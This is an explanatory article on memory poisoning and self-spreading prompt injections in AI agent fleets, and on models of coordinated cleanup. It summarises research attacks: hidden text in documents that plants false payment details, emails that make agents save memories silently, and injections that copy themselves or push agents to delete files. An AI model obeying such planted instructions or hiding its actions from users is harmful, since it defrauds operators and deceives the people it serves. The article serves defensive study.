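# Synchronized cleanup of compromised AI agent fleets

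## What is a compromised agent fleet, and what has to be cleaned?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as file access, email or web requests. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and many can search document collections. If an attacker inserts a false fact or a hidden instruction into those notes or documents, the agent may act on it long afterwards. Security researchers call this poisoning. An operator is the person or organization that runs agents and can change their memory and settings, and a fleet is all the agents of one operator. A fleet is compromised when any source its agents read from contains poisoned content.

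Cleaning a compromised fleet means removing the content that compromised it. Agents exchange emails, files and documents with other people's agents, so the content can return after an operator has removed it, which is called reinfection. One possible answer is synchronized cleanup, in which many independent operators clean their fleets within a window that is short compared with the time reinfection takes. Whether this would be worth the effort depends partly on how agents store text.

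### How agents store and reuse text

A language model works only from the text in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once, so it loses any conversation that leaves the window. Persistent memory addresses this by saving text that the agent can read again in later sessions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes the cycle for an office assistant. An incoming email or a user's request triggers the agent, which handles it and writes the interaction to memory. Depending on the design, the agent saves a summary, a set of extracted facts, a record of steps that worked, or the verbatim text. It tags the new entry and links it to related ones. When the user asks for something later, the agent searches for matching entries, copies them into its context, and acts.

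A retrieval store is a collection of documents that software searches for text relevant to the agent's task. Someone has usually filled it in advance with documents such as contracts or product manuals. Many retrieval stores and some agent memories are vector databases, which store each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search can then find passages on the right subject even if they share no words with the request.

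Suppose a wholesaler has an AI assistant that helps with purchasing. In March a supplier's quarterly report arrives, in which an attacker has hidden a sentence claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that payments should go to a new account. An employee asks the assistant to summarize the report. It does, and also saves a note about the account because payment details look worth keeping. In late April a different employee, who may never have seen the report, asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The assistant searches its memory, finds the note and fills in the attacker's account number.

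The hidden sentence is a prompt injection: text planted where an agent will read it, so that the model follows it as if the user had written it. An ordinary prompt injection can do damage only while the text is in the context window. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says that its effect "typically disappears" when the conversation ends, whereas an agent may recall a planted memory and act on it weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. The wholesaler had no payment due in March, so the trick would have failed if the agent had no memory.

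Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for comparing memory systems under attack, write the cycle as two equations. Let $x_t$ be the user's request in session $t$, $\tau_t$ the full record of that session, and $M_t$ the state of memory once it is over. Then

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the text that the agent retrieves before it starts work, $\rho$ is the search, and $U$ is whatever the memory system does when it writes: extracting facts, merging entries, linking them. The poisoned report appears in a single $\tau_t$. If $U$ keeps the false claim, it is in $M$ from then on, and any later search can bring it back.

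The equations also describe a loop, which complicates cleaning. When the agent acts on a poisoned entry, the action becomes part of the new session's record, which the memory system also stores. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish persistence, where the agent keeps retrieving the original entry, from propagation, where later sessions create new poisoned entries or rewrite harmless ones. By May the wholesaler's memory might hold both the March note and an innocent-looking record of a payment to the new account, and deleting the note would leave that record in place. All five memory systems in the benchmark were susceptible to poisoning, though to quite different degrees.

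### Where poisoned content can sit

The assistant's own memory is only one of the places that the wholesaler would have to check.

- Memory files. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, keeps memory as a folder of readable text files. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, point out that agents of this kind load certain core files into every session. A false line there can affect everything the agent does, while a line in a dated daily note matters only if the agent happens to retrieve it.
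- Vector databases. The bank note may be in one, and so may the supplier's report itself, if the company adds incoming documents to its retrieval store. Reading through such a database by eye is hard, and may take special queries or tools.
- Summaries. An agent that condenses a month of sessions into a paragraph can carry the account number along in fresh wording, which a search for the original sentence would miss. The *MemoryDojo* benchmark accordingly looks for exact copies, for transformed ones that keep the meaning, and for fragments.
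- Shared documents. If the assistant has updated the company's supplier list, every colleague's agent that opens the list now reads the wrong account. The list is an artifact, meaning a file, message or document that an agent reads or writes and that others may read. The original email is another, and it is probably still in the inbox.
- Backups. A snapshot from early April contains the note, and restoring it after the cleanup puts the note back.
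- Skill files. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a kind of task. Users often install skills from public registries. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public OpenClaw skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, just under 2%, and at least one of those poisons the agent's memory.

Uninstalling a malicious skill does not always undo what it did. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious skills that posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled job on the user's computer. The job kept the attacker's connection alive after the user removed the skill. An operator who cleaned only the agent's memory would have left the job in place.

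Much of this material is hard to notice. In experiments by Torres and colleagues, agents stored about 98% of the planted messages, but the average activation rate, which measures how often a planted memory was retrieved and changed what the agent did, was about 60%. Many entries therefore had no visible effect during the test. An operator who removes only the entries behind odd behavior will miss the dormant ones. Users are also unlikely to find them by chance. Zhang and colleagues assume that people do not routinely inspect their agents' memory, which seems right because the notes pile up over weeks and the chat window does not show them.

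### How common poisoning is

The best field evidence comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to write to an assistant's memory. Most were hidden behind a button for summarizing a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and store the company as a trusted source. Free software for making such buttons was marketed as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers.

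All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and Microsoft compares the practice to adware and search-engine manipulation. Each prompt also needed a person to click, and the report describes no case of one passing from assistant to assistant, so these cases are poor evidence of an epidemic. They do show that outsiders already routinely try to write to other people's agent memories. It is unclear how often they succeed, because the 50 prompts are attempts. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Fifty is also probably an undercount, since the sample would not include a button that nobody sent by email.

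Hidden text can also plant a memory in an agent, without a click. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported on a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent reads hidden text on a webpage, stores it as a fact and relies on it weeks later in unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues disclosed the most thorough test of this kind of attack in July 2026. Their model, MemGhost, is trained to write a single email that plants a chosen false memory. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no hint that it had, and acted on it in a later session.

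Over 56 test cases, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule with no user present, and 75% of the time when a user asked for the check. Against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code kit with Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%, respectively. Replacing OpenClaw's memory files with a vector database lowered the success rate for scheduled checks only slightly, to 85.7%.

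These rates should be discounted somewhat. The researchers began with 200 candidate memories and kept the 108 that changed the behavior of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted by hand, so the test leaves out false memories that the agent would have ignored. The emails also started in the inbox, so they didn't have to get past a spam filter. The researchers tested one agent at a time, in isolated environments with made-up users, so the experiment didn't test whether false memories spread between agents.

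In the same experiments, when the user's request also told the agent to report what it had checked and done, MemGhost's success rate against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent's reply revealed the attack. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and a user who has been alerted to it still has to delete it.

Microsoft's cases are real but fairly mild, and their success rate is unknown. MemGhost often succeeds in the laboratory. Neither shows what share of agents in use today carry poisoned content, and nobody seems to have published an estimate.

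### One operator's fleet and many

The wholesaler has a tedious job ahead, but it has the authority to do it. It can list its agents, stop them all on a Friday evening, work through every store and restart on Monday. If one department wants to wait, a manager can overrule it.

Now suppose the supplier sent the same report to forty customers, each with its own agents. The wholesaler can order its own fleet cleaned by Monday, but no one manages all forty fleets, so it can at most ask the other customers to do the same. It cannot inspect their agents' memories and may not even know who the customers are. If one of them never cleans up, and its agent later sends the wholesaler a document containing the false account details, the wholesaler's assistant can save them again.

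The distinction is slightly less clear for assistants that a large provider hosts. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can view and delete their own saved memories, and the provider could presumably remove a known bad entry for all of its customers at once. No one can do that for everyone who runs OpenClaw on their own machine.

Published advice covers only steps that a single organization can take without involving other operators. Microsoft sensibly tells users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they do not recognize, and consider a reset if they have clicked on questionable links. It also gives security teams search queries for finding such links in their own company's email and chat.

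As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of independent organizations cleaning their agents' memories together, though some may have done so without announcing it. The closest documented example is from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills. Unit 42 reports that after researchers exposed malicious skills in the registry, ClawHub partnered with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to screen the skills that people publish. Screening protects every operator who later installs from the registry, without requiring them to coordinate, but it does not remove false entries that a malicious skill has already written into an agent's memory files.

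## How does a cleaned agent get infected again?

Suppose the wholesaler finishes its cleanup on Monday morning. It has deleted the false note about the supplier's bank account, the payment record that followed from it, and the report that started the trouble. The assistant's memory is now clean, but the assistant is as easy to fool as it was in March. If it reads the claim again, it will probably save it again. Whether it is reinfected therefore depends on where other copies survive and how often it comes across one. Epidemiologists use the term "reservoir" for a place outside the cleaned systems where an infection survives and from which it can return. Researchers have demonstrated four routes by which poisoned text can get from a reservoir into an agent's memory.

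### Four routes back into memory

The shortest route is a store that several agents share. If the wholesaler's purchasing and sales agents search the same document collection, and the company cleans only the purchasing agent's memory, that agent's next search can copy the poisoned passage back into its context. Agents can also add to such a store themselves. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of infection through shared files, describes two earlier demonstrations. In one, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, an email assistant automatically adds incoming mail, including a poisoned message, to its retrieval store. When it later drafts an email, it retrieves that message and reproduces the hidden instruction, which then enters the recipient's store in the same way. In the other, by Patlan and colleagues, several people share one agent, so anything one user's session leaves in its memory can affect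 the next user.

An infection can spread through direct messages between agents, without a common store. In June 2026 OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, an automated agent that looks for new prompt injections, and found some that copy themselves. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, quotes at length from OpenAI's September report, *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email gets the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the entire email, including the hidden text, so any agent that handles the reply receives the same instruction. In another, a fake system warning in a dataset led the model to delete the report it was preparing and copy the attack into a file. In a third, a series of plausible-looking messages on Slack, a workplace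 chat service, drew the model away from its task until it forwarded the injection.

Email threads complicate cleanup because replies often quote all the earlier messages, possibly including those the wholesaler's assistant wrote while it was infected. A customer who answers an old thread in June could send the false account number back to the company that had just deleted it.

The third route can operate entirely inside one operator's systems. Many agents wake at regular intervals, without a request from anyone, and read a file of pending tasks. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe how an attack can use this habit in three steps: 

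1. The agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file.
2. Later, the software loads that file into the model's context.
3. The agent takes a high-risk action, such as sending a message or changing its configuration.

The text in the file does nothing until the agent reads it, so Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing, the reverse of the usual assumption in computer security. If an operator empties the agent's memory but overlooks the task file, the agent is infected again when it next wakes up.

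Zha and Wang built a tool that searches an agent framework's source code for places where saved text can re-enter the model's context. It found 31 in three open-source frameworks. In their tests, an attack that began with a single message passed through three agents on each framework, and also from one framework to another, with no further human action. The models they name are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both fairly old and small, and all the agents belonged to the researchers. They also project that where agents wake often, everything within reach could be compromised within minutes, though their results count hops and include no measured times. Spread that fast would leave operators almost no time to coordinate.

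In one of the smaller experiments, switching off messaging stopped the infection from spreading but not from persisting in the agent, while switching off file writing had the opposite effect. An agent that cannot save files therefore has nothing in memory to clean, but it can still reinfect an agent that has just been cleaned.

The remaining route runs through files that people share, with no contact between agents. A buyer at the wholesaler asks the assistant to draft a delivery schedule. The assistant adds a line from its poisoned memory, the buyer sends the schedule to a customer, and someone there asks another assistant to summarize it. That assistant saves the line and later includes it in another document. Each company sees only people exchanging ordinary files, and the route is hard to block because companies don't want to stop exchanging them.

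### Infection through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested this last route in 36 simulated workflows, in settings that included customer support, healthcare operations and planning social gatherings. Each workflow had three to twelve people, each with an assistant that had its own private memory. Over 10 to 20 time steps, people asked their assistants to read, write and edit files on a fixed schedule. The assistants ran on OpenClaw with its default memory file and could not message each other. At the start, one file contained the attack and everything else was clean. The attacker's goals ranged from planting false but harmless preferences, such as a favorite soft drink, to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice.

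The researchers tuned the attack separately for each of four models on 12 workflows that were not in the test. They then left the attack unchanged and ran every test workflow twice per model. They measured how far the infection spread in hops. Hop 1 is an assistant infected by the original file, hop 2 is a second assistant infected by a document the first one wrote, and so on.

| Model | Agents infected | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Clean agents infected when they read a poisoned document | Estimated chance of each further hop |
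|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% | 98% |

The last column corrects for runs that ended while the infection was still moving, which happened in 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It assumes that a chain has the same chance $p$ of continuing at every hop, so that the share of runs reaching hop $h$ is

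$$S(h) = S(1)\,p^{\,h-1}.$$

Half of the surviving chains end every two hops at Luna's 71%, while hardly any end at DeepSeek's 98% before they run out of people to reach.

An agent counts as infected in the table if its memory kept the attacker's goal. Fewer agents also kept the instructions for passing it on. Among the DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents, for example, 98% kept the goal and 71% also kept the instructions. A cleanup would therefore have to cover more agents than just the contagious ones.

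Most assistants that read a poisoned document adopted its contents, as the table shows. The attack spread more slowly because clean assistants didn't often read one. Depending on the model, 18% to 55% of the documents they read were poisoned, because infected assistants did not put the attack into everything they wrote. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the false belief in 83% to 86% of new documents, and the other two models did so about half as often.

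Over periods of up to 15 time steps, infected assistants kept both the belief and the instructions at a rate of about 100%, so waiting did not clear the infection. An agent that nobody cleans remains a source of infection, at least on that timescale.

These figures come from an attack that had outside help, which limits how far they apply elsewhere. Infected assistants sent their drafts to a service run by the attacker, which returned each one with a fresh copy of the attack inserted. The researchers also tested a version without the service, on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A single file fully infected 21% of assistants, and 30% of runs reached hop 2, but only 5% reached hop 4. The main reason the attack stopped spreading was that assistants with it in memory left it out of what they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of documents at the first hop and from roughly 65% after that. The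 comparison is uneven because the model was different and the search for effective wording was smaller, but it suggests that the service contributed a lot.

Every assistant in a workflow also ran the same model, and the attack suited that model. Forty independent companies would probably use a mixture of models. Goals that threaten security spread somewhat less well, reaching 27% of agents when they ran Luna and 91% when they ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

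It is less clear how the strongest current models would do. The search for a working attack took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna, though even Luna's cost under $200 in model calls. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. They expect that more searching would have succeeded, which is plausible given Luna's slow start, but they did not test this.

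### A few agents and documents do most of the spreading

The same researchers built three larger workflows, each with 30 people, about 190 tasks and up to 60 time steps. They planted three poisoned files in each workflow and ran all four models once on each, for 12 runs in total. The infection reached 60% to 100% of agents across all runs, and 60% to 80% in the runs with Luna.

These runs were large enough to estimate the reproduction number, $R$, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. Spread dies out when $R$ stays below 1. For agents infected in the first 15 steps, $R$ ranged from 1.3 for Luna to 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6. It later fell below 1 as clean agents became scarce.

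These estimates are rough because each rests on only 19 to 30 early infections, and a single agent that infected 19 others pushed up the figure for Kimi. The workflow design is a bigger limitation, because the researchers arranged the file sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone. Each agent could catch the infection from two to six independent documents. An $R$ above 1 therefore shows that these models can sustain an outbreak when people share files freely. Nobody has measured $R$ in a real company, where it could be much lower.

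The uneven spread is probably more useful to anyone planning a cleanup. Of the infected agents, 53% infected no one, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly, and each was the most widely read agent in its run. Well-connected agents had more readers but were not easier to infect. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually caught the infection. Luna was a partial exception, since no Luna agent infected more than three others.

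Documents were just as uneven. A poisoned document that infected an agent typically did so about three steps after an assistant wrote it. But one document from step 5 of a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run kept infecting readers for 41 time steps. It infected 14 agents directly and, counting the agents they infected in turn, accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, one line of infection caused no new infections for 23 steps, then infected five more agents because its documents were still in circulation. An operator watching for new infections could easily have declared that outbreak over during that gap.

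In a third case, an assistant read one of the original poisoned files and did not adopt the attack. The file stayed in use, and three other assistants read it. They and the agents downstream of them accounted for 25 of that run's 28 infections. Protecting or cleaning an assistant does not change the file, which can still infect the next assistant that reads it.

For the wholesaler, this suggests starting with the supplier list that every department opens, and leaving the assistant of someone who writes two memos a year until later. The same idea would be harder to apply across companies, because a company usually doesn't know who reads a document once it has been shared outside.

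### Model differences and the effect of a warning

The attacks so far mostly hide instructions in material that an agent handles for some other reason. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied open persuasion, in which one agent talks another into adopting an idea and passing it on. The first experiments used teams of six coding agents working on a joint project. In each team, one agent began with a planted ideology and could only send messages. The other five had coding tasks, private memory files and a shared workspace. Each agent had 30 turns and counted as infected only if its final memory file clearly promoted the ideology.

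A love of whales spread more easily than a belief in AI supremacy, which took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of idea spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest.

To study longer chains, the researchers paired an infected agent with a clean one and let them exchange messages for up to ten turns each. They then erased the conversation, kept the files the agents had saved, and paired the newly infected agents with new partners. Besides ideologies, they tested four instructions to take an action, ranging from saving a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting the user's files. All four spread at a fairly steady rate from one hop to the next. Erasing conversations did not stop them, so restarting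 an agent without cleaning its files is not enough.

Agents in this setup have a file called SOUL.md, which the software adds to the model's standing instructions in every session. Agents passed the infection on in 55% of meetings when it was in that file, but in only 17% when it was in another file. When an infection in another file didn't spread, it was usually because the agent never brought the subject up.

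The ideologies also changed as agents retold them. After several hops, one message advocating American dominance had become a message of concern about the computer systems the agents ran on. In some chains the original ideology faded while the infection rate held up, so even a search for paraphrases could miss the later versions.

Resistance varied widely between models, and capability did not predict it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the action instructions even when they were in its own SOUL.md. It removed them and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, although less so when its SOUL.md was essentially blank. A model can apparently resist one kind of infection and still pass on another. GPT-5.4 had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding teams, but it was about as susceptible to the action instructions as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

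The most encouraging result came from adding one paragraph to the clean agent's SOUL.md that warned of "mind viruses", described as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. The warning made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for new messages specifically to defeat it. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the infectious text from its file.

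If that result applies generally, it considerably weakens the case for synchronized cleanup. An operator could clean its agents at any time, add the warning paragraph, and not worry about reinfection from its neighbors. But the result may not apply generally, because the warning describes ideas that come with a request to spread them, and the wholesaler's false bank details include no such request. Agents pass them on because account numbers belong in invoices. The experiment also tested agents in conversation, and nobody seems to have tried the warning against poisoned documents like those in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which would be an inexpensive and valuable experiment.

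Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the threat to be "real but currently limited". An infection designed for a particular purpose takes effort to produce and may fail on other models, and safeguards against harmful requests also hinder harmful infections. Attackers often have easier options. If a team of coding agents shares one machine, compromising a single agent is enough, and a spammer on a social network can reach everyone directly. The researchers expect self-spreading ideas to become more attractive to attackers as companies use specialized agents that outsiders can reach only through other agents.

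### Does resetting one assistant end an outbreak?

*Share-Borne AI Virus* concludes that resetting an assistant does not keep it clean, because the next poisoned document can infect it again. This is an inference, since the researchers did not reset any assistant partway through a run to test it.

The inference is fairly safe, however, because an agent whose memory has been wiped is much like one that has not yet encountered the attack, and the experiments include many of those. In the 30-agent runs, the initial files were planted with some of the agents. Of the others that later became infected, 90% were infected by the first known poisoned document they read.

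The figures from the smaller workflows allow a rough estimate of how long a reset would last. The lowest share of poisoned documents among those that clean assistants read was 18%, and the lowest chance of adopting the contents was 69%. Together they give about a 12% chance of infection per document, so an assistant would more likely than not be infected again after reading six documents. With the highest figures, 55% and 100%, it would more likely than not be infected after one. The calculation assumes that the mix of documents stays the same and that reads are independent, neither of which is quite true. The result can't be converted into days or weeks, because a time step in the simulation does not correspond to any real length of time.

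The attacker's service is the main complication. If defenders blocked it, documents already in circulation could still infect readers, but new ones would no longer receive a fresh copy of the attack. The researchers argue that blocking it would matter less than it seems, because in their logs, assistants write the goal and the instructions into a draft before they contact the service. So the assistants do some of the copying, but the researchers' test without the service suggests that copying then fails much more often. If so, resetting assistants one at a time might work better than the researchers imply.

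Papadopoulos and colleagues come closer to calling for synchronized cleanup. They write that once much of a network is infected, removing the infection means "resetting most infected agents at once", or it will recolonize the network. A footnote makes an exception for a "vaccine", something like their warning paragraph. They too are reasoning about what would happen, and did not run an experiment comparing simultaneous resets with staggered ones. Whether simultaneous resets are necessary depends on how quickly agents are reinfected compared with how quickly operators can act, and neither study measures that outside a simulation.

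### What has been seen in deployment

All the chains of infection described above, including OpenAI's examples, took place in simulations or in researchers' own test systems. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company observed no impact outside simulated tool calls, and CBINEWS adds that OpenAI had seen no sign of such attacks in real security incidents.

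According to the passage that CBINEWS quotes, OpenAI had given the attacking system the additional goal of producing injections that make the model repeat them on a public output channel. The finding therefore shows that OpenAI's models were vulnerable to a deliberate attempt, although *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes the injections as having emerged during training, which could suggest that they appeared by accident. OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks it uses in training, and expects future models to resist it better.

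People have tried to infect agents in the wild. The best-known venue is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 posts within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined real activity on the site and found several attempts to start a self-spreading idea, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

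They also tested their own methods on a local imitation of Moltbook, but these mostly did no better. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the attack, and an infected agent's posts carried too weak a version of the attack to infect the next agent. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware, an installation script that overwrote the agent's SOUL.md.

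There appears to be no documented case of an operator cleaning an agent's memory and another operator's agent then poisoning it again. The closest recorded case is the scheduled job that remained after malicious OpenClaw skills were gone, which happened on one machine at a time. The lack of cases is some evidence that reinfection between companies is still rare, but it would be stronger if operators routinely checked their agents' memories after a cleanup. Without those checks, they can't distinguish an assistant that picked up the same false account number again in June from one that was never cleaned properly in May.

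## When does the timing of cleanup decide whether an infection dies out?

Suppose the forty companies that received the supplier's report each clean their agents once a month. They could all do it on the first of the month, or each could pick its own day. The work is the same, but with separate days there is always some company that hasn't cleaned yet and can send the false account number to one that has. A small model shows when this makes a difference. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are round ones rather than estimates. It treats each operator as a single unit that is either infected or clean, and it has three quantities:

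- $b$ is the number of others that one infected operator infects per day. At $b = 0.1$, it infects one every ten days.
- $T$ is the number of days between one operator's cleanups.
- $q$ is the probability that a cleanup removes the infection completely.

The model assumes even mixing, meaning every operator is equally likely to exchange files with every other. It also assumes that only a few operators are infected, so nearly all of their contacts are clean, and that there is no source of infection outside the group. An infected operator stays infected until a cleanup succeeds, and can be reinfected immediately afterward.

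### Thresholds for synchronized and staggered cleanup

If everyone cleans on the same day, the number of infected operators grows by a factor of $e^{bT}$ between rounds, and each round leaves a share $1-q$ of them infected. One full cycle therefore multiplies the number by $(1-q)e^{bT}$. The infection dies out if this is below 1, which means

$$bT < -\ln(1-q).$$

Now suppose the cleanup dates are spread evenly over the $T$ days. An operator catches the infection at a random point between two of its own cleanups, so the next one is $T/2$ days away on average. Each failed cleanup adds another $T$ days, and on average there are $(1-q)/q$ failures before a success. A new infection therefore lasts

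$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-q}{q} = T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

days on average. Multiplying by $b$ gives the reproduction number, which is below 1 if

$$bT < \frac{2q}{2-q}.$$

Third, operators may clean at random times, once every $T$ days on average. An infection then lasts $T/q$ days on average, and it dies out only if $bT < q$. The table shows the longest interval that still ends the infection when $b = 0.1$.

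| Chance that a cleanup works ($q$) | Synchronized | Evenly staggered | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 46 days | 19.6 days | 9.9 days |
| 0.9 | 23 days | 16.4 days | 9 days |
| 0.5 | 6.9 days | 6.7 days | 5 days |

With very thorough cleaning, operators who clean at the same time can wait more than twice as long between rounds as operators on separate schedules. If half of all cleanups fail, they can wait only about six hours longer. Synchrony helps because an operator's neighbors are cleaned when it is, so they can't reinfect it. When many cleanups fail, many neighbors stay infected even if everyone cleans at once. On a staggered schedule, even perfect cleaning fails if the interval $T$ is too long, because the limit on $bT$ never rises above 2. The synchronized limit grows without bound as the cleanup success rate $q$ approaches 1.

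So the first question about a proposed joint cleanup is how well the cleaning works. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from planting to repair, 86.3% of poisoned cases passed the removal test. If cleanup of whole operators succeeded at that rate, the limits would be about 20 days for synchronized cleanup and 15 days for staggered cleanup.

Timing decides the outcome only when the cleanup interval falls between the two limits. At $q = 0.9$, cleaning every ten days will end the infection on any regular schedule, while cleaning every thirty days won't end it even if operators synchronize. The limits also depend on $b$. If an infected operator infects another only every hundred days, the range is 164 to 230 days, and an ordinary quarterly cleanup would be enough. If it infects one a day, the range is about 1.6 to 2.3 days, and few companies could clean that often,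 whether or not they synchronize.

### How much of the gain is due to synchrony?

The closest published counterpart to this model concerns trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. In *Mass drug administration*, Gao, Lietman and colleagues (2017) asked whether field teams need to treat a whole community at once or could give each child a yearly dose on their birthday. They compared synchronized, evenly staggered and random treatment in a model where people also recover naturally. A poisoned memory file does not recover on its own, and without natural recovery their formulas reduce to the thresholds above.

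In the worked example, yearly treatment ends the infection if it cures at least 59.3% of people per round when synchronized, 65.1% when staggered, and 90% when random. Treating everyone exactly once a year, rather than at random, lowers the required cure rate by about 25 percentage points, and treating them all on the same day lowers it by about six more.

*Pulse strategy for suppressing spreading on networks* (Liu, Zhou and Van Mieghem, 2019) reports that synchronized curing of a computer network needs 36.8% fewer cures than the usual model, in which each node recovers at random times. Random timing is a weak benchmark, though, because by the staggered formula above, regular but unsynchronized cleaning would already save 33.3% of cures. At that level of thoroughness, the forty companies could get most of the benefit without coordinating if each kept to its own fixed cleanup date.

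This weakens the case for synchrony, but mainly as a way to end an infection. Gao and colleagues describe synchronized treatment as "far more effective" than staggered treatment at lowering the share of people infected, and staggered treatment as only slightly better than random. Their formulas support this when rounds are too infrequent to end the infection. With $b = 0.1$, $q = 0.9$ and a cleanup every 40 days, the average share of infected operators settles at about 42% if they synchronize, 69% if they stagger and 78% if they clean at random. Operators who can't eliminate an infection may therefore still want to synchronize to reduce it.

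Synchronizing cleanups helps less when an infection spreads very fast. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on agents, projects what happens if each infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle while occasional manual resets clear 5% of infections per cycle. Even with Kimi-K2.5, the most cautious model in the projection, about 95% of agents end up infected. If operators grouped the same number of cleanups into synchronized rounds with $q = 0.9$, the average infected share would fall only to about 88%. Ending the infection would take a round roughly every two cycles. The projection assumes the rate of five contacts per cycle, which probably affects the result more than any property of the model being attacked.

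Many operators will clean when they notice something wrong, rather than on a shared or fixed schedule. Byers and Castle (2005), in *Areawide models comparing synchronous versus asynchronous treatments*, simulated two rules for when to treat insect pests in a grid of fields. Growers either sprayed each field when its own pest count passed a threshold or sprayed every field when the average count passed it. Joint spraying left fewer pests and took fewer treatments at every growth and dispersal rate they tried, because no untreated fields remained as refuges. The joint rule also treats fields that look fine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Treating agents that look fine is probably a further advantage, because many poisoned memories are dormant.

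The effect of timing also depends on the size of the group. *Of Lice and Math* modeled head lice in groups that treat themselves every four days. Compared with synchronized treatment, unsynchronized treatment made the infestation last almost 50% longer among three people and almost twice as long among twenty. When everyone was treated at the same time, how readily the lice moved between heads hardly affected the duration. This finding doesn't carry over well to agents. A louse leaves its old head when it moves to a new one, but a poisoned document that spreads to another agent leaves a copy with the first, so spread between rounds still makes synchronized cleanup less effective.

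### How short does the cleanup window have to be?

Forty companies will not finish at the same instant. Suppose all operators start out infected and clean one after another at an even pace over $W$ days, and every cleanup works. On day $t$, a share $1 - t/W$ of them has yet to clean. An operator that cleans on day $s$ is exposed to those latecomers for the rest of the window, so its chance of catching the infection again is about

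$$\int_s^W b\left(1-\frac{t}{W}\right)dt = \frac{b(W-s)^2}{2W}.$$

The average of this over all cleanup dates from 0 to $W$ is $bW/6$. With $b = 0.1$, roughly 10% of operators have the infection again at the end of a six-day window, and under 2% at the end of a one-day window. Operators who clean first run the highest risk, which is a problem for anyone recruiting volunteers to go first.

The formula holds only when $bW$ is small, because it leaves out infections spread by reinfected operators. Including them raises the six-day figure to 11%. For a thirty-day window the figure is 55%, so a month-long campaign would end with most participants infected even if nobody made a mistake.

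A very short window is worthwhile only if the cleaning is reliable. At $q = 0.9$, about 10% of operators stay infected because their cleanup failed. Cutting the window from six days to one would reduce the total infected at the end from about 20% to about 12%. Without further action, half of all operators would be infected again after about 20 days instead of 14. At $q = 0.5$, the same cut would make hardly any difference.

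Software can sometimes shorten the window easily. In *The pulse treatment of computer viruses*, Yang and Yang (2014) point out that new antivirus software spreads quickly over the internet and works as soon as it runs, so it can cure many computers almost simultaneously. To their knowledge, their model of a computer virus was the first to include this effect. As in the model above, the virus dies out when its reproduction number is below 1 and persists when it is above 1.

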